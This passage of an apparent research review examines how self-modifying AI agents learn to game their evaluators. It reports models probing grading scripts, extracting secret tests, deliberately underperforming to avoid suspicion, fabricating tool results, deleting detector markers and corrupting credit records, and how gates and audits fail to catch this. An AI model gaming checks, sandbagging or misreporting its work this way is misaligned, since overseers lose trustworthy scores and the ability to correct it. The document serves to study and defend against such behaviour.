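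Later work casts serious doubt on these results, which, taken at face value, show a learned preference, stored in the weights, for outputs that look correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

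The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may still show what a model can learn from a badly broken reward, which matters for self-modifying agents because their evaluators can have bugs too.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Here too, training changed the model's weights, so the model learned the tendency and it was not just selected.

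Both studies concern answers to users, not an agent's edits to itself. In a self-modification loop, the nearest equivalent to those answers is the explanation an agent attaches to each edit. If a reviewer decides whether to accept an edit after a few minutes of reading, the agent could learn to write more persuasive explanations without making better edits.

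## Agents that predict the evaluator

A self-modifying agent may learn a statistical habit from its record, such as making short edits because they tend to pass. It may also form a model of the evaluator. For example, it may work out that the evaluator never runs slow tests, so any edit that breaks only slow operations will pass. Such a model can be useful in situations that the record doesn't cover.

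### Habits and models

Suppose the coding agent's evaluator skips every test that takes more than a minute. The agent has proposed 50 simplifications to the file-import code, and 40 have passed. Some of them broke the import of very large files, which only the slow tests check.

An agent with a habit will propose more import edits, whereas one that has worked out the one-minute limit can predict that a careless edit to the backup routine will also pass, although it has never edited that routine. The second agent has learned about the tests, so it can apply that knowledge to every type of edit they cover.

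The two agents also react differently if the developers remove the limit. An agent that keeps a plain average would need 30 rejections in a row before its estimate for import edits fell from 80 to 50 percent. An agent that understands the limit could adjust after seeing one slow test in a log. This helps developers who have just repaired the evaluator, because the agent stops proposing the bad edits sooner.

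Xie and colleagues found that forecasting results helped the agents they tested. But an agent that submits only the drafts it expects to pass leaves fewer rejections in the log, and an auditor could have learned a lot from those rejections about what the agent was trying to do.

As long as the evaluator rewards what the developers want, an agent pursuing the developers' goal may propose the same edits as one trying to get its edits accepted. Telling them apart requires changing what the agent believes about the evaluator and checking whether its behavior changes.

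### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how reward-seeking language models are, meaning how much their behavior depends on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

Researchers chose pairs of coding styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If the first copy uses single quotes much more often than the second, the model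 is following the grader's preference over the users'.

Each copy needs a second party with the opposite preference because a model might otherwise assume that everyone agrees with the grader. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored one style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. In OpenAI's example of the improved design, graders reward one way of building a list and a fictional EU law requires another.

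Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

Højmark and colleagues measure the result as a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate in copy 1) − logit(rate in copy 2), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This scale gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

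### More attention to the grader during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

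The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises in which the model works as an agent. Those exercises are the closest to self-modification, so the evidence is weakest for the most relevant tasks.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this.

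| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader said to reward task completion | Broke its promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so nearly all of its change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made it behave much better, at least while it expected to be graded. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

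The method can also help show whether a model has learned a habit or has learned to predict what the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. After this training, gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to the grader's preferences in coding style, even though the invented documents never mentioned test files, which suggests it had learned more than a narrow trick. Its average shift towards the grader on one style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

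So gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something general about satisfying graders, but the evidence that Kimi had is weaker. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. All the evidence of growth during ordinary training comes from one run.

### A failed replication on Olmo 3

In December 2026, a researcher who writes as vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

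Olmo may have had too little of this training. The early o3 checkpoint showed only a small gap in the honesty experiment, and an effect that grows during training might not appear in a shorter run. Olmo may also have a less definite concept of a grader than o3, in which case documents about graders would affect its behavior less.

A null result on Olmo could mean that the measurement failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. Their models could often state an implanted fact when asked but failed to use it while coding. A null result on Olmo would be more convincing if the same documents produced a large gap in a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

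It is also possible that o3's training had some unusual feature and that most reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect. One positive and one negative result aren't enough to show how common the effect is.

### When attention to reward beats local skill

The toy model in *Physics of RL* could explain why training runs differ. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a local skill, a method that works on that kind of task without any thought about reward. Its expected reward is

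R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on the local skill. Training makes reasoning about reward more common whenever s is greater than l. Both approaches also improve with practice, but each gets practice only when the AI uses it.

Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Reasoning about reward works better, but the local skill gets 99 percent of the practice. If l rises above 0.6 before p has grown much, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and becomes rarer. It can prevail on a single kind of task only if it starts ahead of a local skill that improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill despite little practice.

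Training on many kinds of task can change the outcome. Suppose practice at reasoning about reward on one kind of task improves it a tenth as much on every other kind, while local skills don't transfer. With 50 kinds of task, reasoning about reward then improves 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as fast as with one, and each local skill improves no faster.

The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to prevail. In the simulations, each tenfold reduction in the starting p multiplies the required number of kinds of task by about the same factor. A low starting p or a narrow set of tasks could therefore explain a result like Olmo's, but testing that would require measuring both in each run.

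The conclusion depends on two assumptions, that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills. Readers of the post objected that this reasoning takes effort, which the model leaves out, and that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Careful debugging does too, so varied training might favor it as much as reward-seeking. The model also assumes that local skill doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward. Dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win, because knowing what the grader rewards is more useful to an AI that can do the task.

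These are hypotheses about training, and Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition may make it easier to test them on real runs.

### From trained models to self-modifying agents

The o3 experiments and the toy model concern changes to a model's weights, not edits to a harness. These studies did not measure whether an agent's edits to its own harness became more reward-seeking over time.

The findings could still apply indirectly. A model that learned to look for the grader's preferences during training may keep doing so when developers put it in a self-modification loop. If it can read the test script, it might guess which edits the gate accepts before it has any record of accepted edits, so deleting the record would not remove the tendency.

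Højmark and colleagues collect several cases of models investigating or anticipating an evaluator. On some of their own tests, o3 checkpoints opened or searched for the grading script in up to a third of attempts. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

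In the last example, the Claude model was anticipating how someone might react to a score that was too good, and a tally of accepted edits could not produce that behavior.

### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Developers could respond by building a better gate, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can judge every possible edit correctly. Its three main theorems come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

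In this model, an agent is a program whose true score is 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually finishes and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate is also a program. It reads the code of the current agent and of a candidate replacement, and it must always finish with a verdict. A perfect gate would accept every candidate that scores higher than the current agent and reject all others.

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that a perfect gate exists and derives a contradiction:

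1. Let the current agent be a program that prints 0. Its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the gate on the current agent and on the candidate's own code. If the gate's verdict is "accept", the candidate prints 0. If the verdict is "reject", it prints 1.
3. Suppose the gate accepts the candidate. The candidate then prints 0 and scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
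4. Suppose the gate rejects it. The candidate then prints 1 and scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

The gate is wrong in both cases, so it wasn't perfect. Step 2 requires a program that can use its own complete code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The candidate always finishes because the gate does.

Adding a special rule for this candidate doesn't help, because the changed gate is a new program and a new candidate will defeat it. The argument also works for more realistic scores, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and at least one program scores higher than another.

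A gate can avoid accepting bad edits by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine is a more useful example of a gate that guards against only the first error, since it accepts only changes it can prove beneficial. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires such a proof misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, if the current agent runs forever on the test input, any replacement that prints 1 is better. But proving this requires proving that the current agent never finishes, and no reliable proof system can do that for every program that runs forever.

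### How much the theorem adds

Theorem 1 is close to a result that Henry Rice published in 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice showed that no program can always decide from another program's code whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Scoring higher than a fixed current agent is such a property. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that exploits the gate and extend the result to searching for improvements.

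The theorem guarantees that, in the worst case, the gate misjudges at least one candidate. A real proposer might never write that candidate, so the gate could still judge every edit in a ten-year project correctly. The false acceptance rates that ZayxShawn measured are a better guide to what happens in practice.

An agent that learns from acceptance would also have little reason to propose the candidate in the proof, because it gains nothing from a rejected edit, even a good one. It could gain by proposing a bad edit that it expects to pass, but it can do that by exploiting a gap in the tests, without building a candidate that runs the gate inside itself.

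### Search, randomness and secrecy

Theorem 2 shows that no program can be a gate that always succeeds, even if the gate only has to pick one real improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. This is true even if the gate can read the proposer's code.

The proof uses a proposer whose list has one unusual candidate followed by endless copies of the current agent. The candidate runs the search procedure on this list, then prints 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if the procedure picks anything else or nothing. If the procedure picks the candidate, it has picked a program no better than the current agent. If it doesn't, it has missed the only real improvement on the list.

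Theorem 1 also rules out a gate that flips coins, finishes after every possible sequence of flips, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on every pair of programs. For each pair, such a gate would have only finitely many sequences of flips. A deterministic program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which contradicts Theorem 1.

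Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the proposer can learn from the gate's behavior. If the gate changes over time, each of its states still has a candidate that defeats it. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, but that doesn't show that people are reliable reviewers.

### Learning to predict the gate

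In an appendix, Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to systems in which separate agents propose changes, review them and apply them. They combine the whole system into one program and repeat the argument. The only new condition is that replacing the proposer can make the difference between success and failure.

A proposer could learn to predict the reviewer from earlier verdicts, from the reviewer's comments and scores, or by asking in advance whether the reviewer would accept a change. Most of the self-modifying agents that keep a record of past edits have at least one of these sources of information.

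The formal proof, however, uses a candidate that runs the gate's exact code, whereas a learned prediction will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a candidate predicts the gate's verdict correctly 90 percent of the time, and behaves badly if it expects acceptance and well if it expects rejection. The gate would be wrong whenever the prediction is right, so it would misjudge such candidates 90 percent of the time. That falls short of the proof's certainty, but it would still make the gate useless against them.

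Moser and colleagues note that the construction fails if the proposer has no information about the gate. Withholding that information would also prevent the proposer from learning which of its edits helped, so developers would lose the benefits that Yu and colleagues found in a record of past edits.

### What a time limit restores

Real evaluations have time limits, which restore a useful guarantee. Suppose the gate considers at most 10 candidates, gives the proposer a fixed time to produce each one, and runs each for at most one minute. It accepts the first candidate whose score within that minute beats the current agent's. Theorem 3 shows that this gate always finishes, accepts only candidates that raise the timed score, and accepts one if any of the 10 would raise it.

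The candidate from Theorem 1 can no longer cause a contradiction. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate's tests alone take more than a minute, so it would run out of time and score 0.

The guarantee covers only the timed score. A candidate that uses a quick guess about the gate can't make the gate wrong about what happened during the test, but can still behave worse afterwards or on tasks the test leaves out.

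The true score can fall at every accepted edit, even without any attempt to exploit the gate. Moser and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2 with a chain of programs, which has four versions when there are six tasks. "Fast" means the agent solves the task within the time limit, "slow" means it does so later, and "fail" means it never does.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Timed score | True score |
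|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 6 |
| After edit 1 | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fail | 1 | 5 |
| After edit 2 | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fail | Fail | 2 | 4 |
| After edit 3 | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3 | 3 |

Each edit makes one slow solution fast and loses another slow solution. The timed score counts the gain but not the loss, so the gate accepts all three edits. The chain then ends because no slow solutions are left.

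The example is extreme because few developers would start with an agent that never finishes in time. It also assumes that a slow solution is worth as much as a fast one. If users need an answer within a minute, the timed score is the right measure and every edit in the table is an improvement. But for an agent that writes software overnight, the edits would be a serious loss.

This proof involves no learning, but learning could make such trades more common. An agent might notice that edits which make programs stop early tend to pass, and make a habit of proposing them. An agent that had worked out the time limit could search all of its code for slow solutions to give up. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss, though Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the agent also learned when to expect those tests.

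## Edits that alter the evaluator, the records or the credit

SkillOpt's rule about static spreadsheet values exploited a gap in the grader but did not change it, so the developers could still score any two versions of the agent in the same way. They would lose that ability if an edit could change the code that scores the agent, writes its logs or credits its edits. Later versions would inherit the altered code and learn from its output.

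Suppose the coding agent's own code saves its test results. The agent solves 24 of its 40 tasks, gives wrong answers on 10 and crashes on 6. A careless rewrite of the saving code leaves out every task that crashes. The recorded success rate rises from 60 percent (24 of 40) to 71 percent (24 of 34), and the gate accepts the rewrite.

The rewrite also changes which later edits raise the score. Turning a wrong answer into a crash now raises it to 24 out of 33, while turning a crash into a wrong answer, often the first step toward a correct one, lowers it to 24 out of 35. An agent that learns from these scores will come to prefer edits that cause crashes.

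A scorer can also be faulty without any interference from the agent. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports 39 runs that scored above their parent. In eight of them, some or all of the gain came from scorer faults that the developers later fixed. Developers can repair a faulty scorer and rescore everything when all versions share it, but if each lineage carries its own altered scorer, scores from different lineages are not comparable, and the logs that might show where the scorers diverged may be wrong too.

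### EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic

The earliest well-known case comes from EURISKO, a program that wrote and tested its own problem-solving heuristics. Douglas Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic had a Worth, a rating of its usefulness from 0 to 1000. When several heuristics applied to a task, the program preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal. The ratings worked much like a hyper-heuristic's estimates of its operators.

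The feedback often worked well. EURISKO once generalised a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant more often, but it never was, so the program deleted the new version. EURISKO also wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each only some chance of being followed, and kept the ones that did well.

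One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see what made it so good. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 corrupted only the credit assignment. It did not need to change the conjectures' ratings, and the conjectures themselves may have been excellent. Under the running-average rule used by hyper-heuristics, false credit can quickly raise a heuristic's score. With a learning rate of 0.5, a heuristic that starts at 500 and receives credit for nine finds worth 1000 each ends at 999, even if it contributed to none of them. EURISKO's bookkeeping was more complicated, but any system that rewards the contributors named in a record has this weakness if the contributors can edit the record.

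A false rating could also spread. Another EURISKO heuristic was to generalise any operator with a long history of success. H59's record made it a natural candidate, and the resulting variants might credit themselves in the same way.

Lenat found this kind of problem particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

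In a second bug, EURISKO judged its own heuristics and produced a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, this rule was among the first it deleted. If EURISKO had deleted its heuristics in a different order, it could have lost much of what it had learned.

H59 is a single anecdote from the program's author, but it shows that a self-modifying program can corrupt credit without understanding the evaluator. The program only had to produce a rule that wrote to the list of discoverers, which the rating system used to assign credit.

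### Missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code but cannot change the archive or the rule that picks parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model behind the agents. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log it reported that six database tests had passed without running any of them. Sakana AI adds that these false logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

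The researchers asked the system to stop this and ran it for 150 iterations. They scored each agent on three programming tasks. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log showed no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to its records of real ones. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

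One agent reached the maximum score after only two modifications in its lineage. The last one reorganised the tool log and removed the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent tool calls. The researchers noticed because the system kept a record of every code change. A system that deployed its highest-scoring agent without further checks would have deployed this one.

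The agent may not have been trying to defeat the detector. It could not see the checking code, and comments in the modified code describe the change as a move to a more structured format. The agent could have broken the detector by accident while tidying the code, and selection would then have favoured the change. But it did break an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents gamed the score more often when they could read the checking code, which suggests knowledge of the evaluator made such edits more likely. They give no counts, so the size of that effect is unknown.

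The second-best agent, with a score of 1.67, is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a partial but genuine solution. Agents in its lineage improved the logging of tool calls and tried, among other things, deleting invented calls from the model's output. Deleting them stops a false test result from misleading the agent later, but it also removes the text that the detector looks for. The score alone can't separate these two effects.

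In the marker problem, the agents could not change the scoring function or the selection rule, but their own code wrote the log that the detector read. Protecting code, as EURISKO did, would therefore not have prevented the problem. A system can avoid it by scoring something other than that log. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores each finished solution on hidden data and does not let the agent under test change the selection rule.

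### Types of tampering

To find out how common such edits are, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined the published records of five systems. They classify each problematic edit in two ways. The first is the function it affects:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent
- evaluation, which turns its outputs into scores
- selection, which decides what to keep
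- recording, which stores versions and results
- propagation, which passes code, memory or context to later iterations

The second is the obligation it breaks. This table gives the seven obligations, with constructed examples for the coding agent.

| Obligation | What should be true | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | The agent treats a faster run as proof of a correct program |
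| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened | The log shows 26 solved tasks when the agent solved 24 |
| Procedural integrity | The process follows its rules | The agent skips a required second test run |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads tasks reserved for the final test |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files stay intact | An edit changes one of the tests |
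| Provenance | Each result has the correct source | The old version's score appears under the new version's name |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | The results leave out tasks that crashed |

H59 would count as a breach of provenance in recording because it named the wrong source for a discovery. The missing markers are harder to classify because they could count as an incomplete record, damage to a protected part of the log, or a breach of the rule against changing markers.

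### A test with planted edits

Real code changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues made a test set by planting edits in recorded changes from AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the edits in pairs, with one edit that broke an obligation and another that made a harmless change at the same place for the same apparent purpose. The pairing was meant to stop an auditor from succeeding just by recognising Sol's writing style.

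The researchers gave the auditors two tasks. In the first (1,765 examples), the auditor judged a particular piece of code. In the second (1,801 examples), which is closer to real auditing, it searched a whole change for problems without being told where to look.

| Auditor | Correct judgements of a given piece of code | Planted breaches found in a search | Harmless planted edits flagged in a search | Cost of the search test |
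|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for auditing | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The best models are useful for auditing, especially if a person checks what they flag. The fine-tuned Qwen model found most of the breaches, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

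Auditors were much worse at classifying breaches than at finding them. Luna named the correct function for 40.2 percent of the planted breaches and the correct obligation for 46.0 percent, counting missed breaches as wrong answers. Among the breaches it found, Luna was right about 54 percent of the time on function and 61 percent on obligation.

### Rates in five systems

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the audit of real changes because it was cheap and fairly accurate. Besides the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, they examined ADAS, which searches for better agent designs; AFlow, which searches for better workflows; and ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

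As a check on the results, the last column of the table shows how many harmless edits per iteration would produce the reported rate if there were no tampering and Luna had an independent 6.3 percent chance of wrongly flagging each edit.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
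| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

With ten harmless edits, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48 percent. False alarms alone could therefore easily explain the rates for AFlow and ScientistOne. They could also explain much of the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, since real changes often contain many edits across several files.

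Independent false alarms explain the ADAS results less well. Twenty-nine harmless edits per iteration would produce about 1.8 findings on average, but the audit reported 1.12. Nearly every iteration had a finding, and few had several. This could be because many versions share the same real problem, because Luna misread the same harmless feature each time, or because Luna tended to stop searching after its first finding.

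The 6.3 percent false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary edits. The harmless planted edits sat in the same places as breaches and had the same apparent purpose, so they may have been unusually easy to mistake for tampering. If each change contains ten harmless edits, and one change in five also contains a real breach, a 6.3 percent rate produces an average of 0.63 false findings and 0.15 real ones per change, so only about a fifth of the findings are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 60 percent of the findings would be real.

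Luna also missed a quarter of the planted breaches, so the true rates could be higher than the false-alarm calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings to see whether it performed as well on real changes as it had in the test. The share of findings from real changes that people confirm is the most useful number here, because it doesn't depend on how closely the planted edits resemble real ones.

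### What counts as tampering

Wang and colleagues describe tampering as a shortcut that raises the measured score without improving the agent. Their labels are broader because they depend on how the code changed, regardless of the agent's intent or whether the change helped it. The careless rewrite that dropped crashed tasks would count as tampering, and so would an accidental logging error that lowered the score.

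This broad definition is suitable for judging whether an agent is learning from sound data, because the agent will learn the same wrong thing from a false log whether or not the error was deliberate. But the rate for ADAS does not mean that its agents cheated in 84.6 percent of iterations.

About 59 percent of the Hyperagents system's 425 findings concerned evaluation. Hyperagents could not change the official evaluator, so these findings must involve other code, such as checks that the agents ran on themselves. Errors in that code could still mislead the agents about which edits to try next, without directly changing the official scores.

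Some of these findings may also be due to the choice of tasks. One of the two main tasks was to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, so improving the agent meant changing how it judged papers. An auditor could mistake such a change for a change to how the agent itself was evaluated.

The audit also compares the systems' findings by category. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30 percent of findings concerned recording, whereas execution was the most common category in ADAS and ScientistOne. These comparisons are weak because Luna made frequent classification errors and some of the samples are tiny. ScientistOne had only 17 findings, of which seven (41 percent) concerned execution.

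### Persistence in the best agents

An edit that corrupts the records matters more if later agents inherit it. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of each system's best agent and counted the findings that remained active. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. They could not reconstruct lineages for ADAS because too little information had been published. In the two systems with the longest runs, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations.

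These edits may have persisted without helping the agents win, because a harmful or useless edit can survive by sharing a lineage with a good one. Whitacre and colleagues called this problem genetic hitchhiking. The counts also aren't obviously high. An average iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 1.18 findings, so three average edits would account for the 3.5 in its best agents. If those agents' lineages contained more than three edits and most findings persisted, the agents had fewer findings per edit than the system as a whole.

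Other results suggest that much of the improvement in these systems was real. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that search, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues' best hyperagents had a median accuracy of 71 percent on papers that were unavailable during the search, compared with 63 percent for an existing human-designed reviewing system. Altered search records could not by themselves produce these gains, though the agents may still contain edits that distort what they learn next.

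A direct test would be to remove each flagged edit from a winning agent and score both versions with an evaluator that neither can affect. If the score stayed the same, the edit was probably inherited without helping the agent win. Researchers could also compare the number of findings per edit in winning and abandoned lineages.

To show that the agents had learned to tamper, researchers would need evidence that earlier verdicts made tampering more common, which neither test would provide. The findings from the first ten iterations are poor evidence of such learning, because the agents had received few verdicts by then.

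## Methods for keeping accepted edits useful

Developers can counter drift by changing which score decides acceptance, how much evidence the gate requires, how much credit each edit type gets, how the proposer spreads its attempts, or how the evaluator works. The constructed example with useful, neutral and test-specific edits is a good check on these remedies, because some that sound sensible still leave its gain per proposal below zero.

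### Hidden scores for acceptance

Srikanth and colleagues designed AIDE², a system that improves an AI research agent by having a second agent, the proposer, rewrite its code. On each task, such as training a model to make predictions, the research agent works within a fixed budget and sees only its score on visible tests. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The system accepts a rewrite only if the research agent's average hidden score across tasks beats the best so far. A rewrite therefore gains nothing by merely helping the research agent exploit the visible tests or by spending more money.

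In an eight-day run, the proposer wrote 99 rewrites and the gate accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by a production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the gate rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a gate that used that score would have accepted them. Some may have been real improvements that did poorly on the hidden data by chance, since several missed by less than the normal variation between runs. But the two scores disagree often enough that the choice between them matters.

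The improvements carried over to four benchmarks that played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
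| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The weather result comes from three runs on one task, and on FML-Bench the last three agents scored too close together to rank. Even so, overfitting to the selection tasks can't explain gains over the starting agent on all four.

Reward hacking also fell, although the grade didn't measure it. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels, a kind of task that wasn't in the run, and then used each kernel to train a model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster by itself but crashed in training or lost over half of that speedup there. The rate was 55 percent of 38 cases for the starting agent, 39 percent for the agent from step 47, 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-engineered one.

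Hacks fell from 21 cases to 12 in one lineage, and nobody isolated the cause. The loop added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would decide the model's score, which may have contributed. The rate can also fall if an agent speeds up fewer kernels, since a kernel with no speedup can't count as a hack.

The loop also found a fault in one task's hidden scorer, which crashed on every test case if any one failed. Instead of exploiting the fault, the loop repaired it with a small patch that remains in the final agent. The patch would also tend to raise the grade, because a solution that fails one case no longer loses credit for the others. More worryingly, an agent that can repair a hidden scorer may also be able to damage one.

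Hidden scores don't keep out useless code that arrives alongside something useful. The final agent, for example, includes a penalty meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. Replays of its runs on the other benchmarks showed that the penalty had never changed which solution it chose.

The biggest gap is that the proposer reads the hidden grades of all earlier versions, so it can adapt to the hidden data over 99 rounds, even though the separation stops the research agent from doing so while it works.

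### Telling the proposer less

*SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a search for more efficient harnesses. The system freezes a candidate before the held-out test and never returns the results to the search. If the candidate fails, the system rejects it without another attempt to fix it. The drawback is that the proposer can't learn from those failures.

A compromise is to tell the proposer only whether a candidate beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with Claude agents that trained models on eight datasets. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit answer as with full scores.

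One-bit answers reveal little about the test data because few sequences of them are possible. With 50 submissions, seven of them improvements, about 14 million sequences are possible, which amounts to 24 bits of information. With 5,000 test examples, this limits the error in the seventh best score to 4.7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 40 tasks, the same formula gives a limit of 53 points, so an agent with so few tasks gets no useful guarantee.

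One-bit feedback also doesn't reduce drift, because it still reveals whether each edit was accepted or rejected, which is all the proposer learns from in the three-type example.

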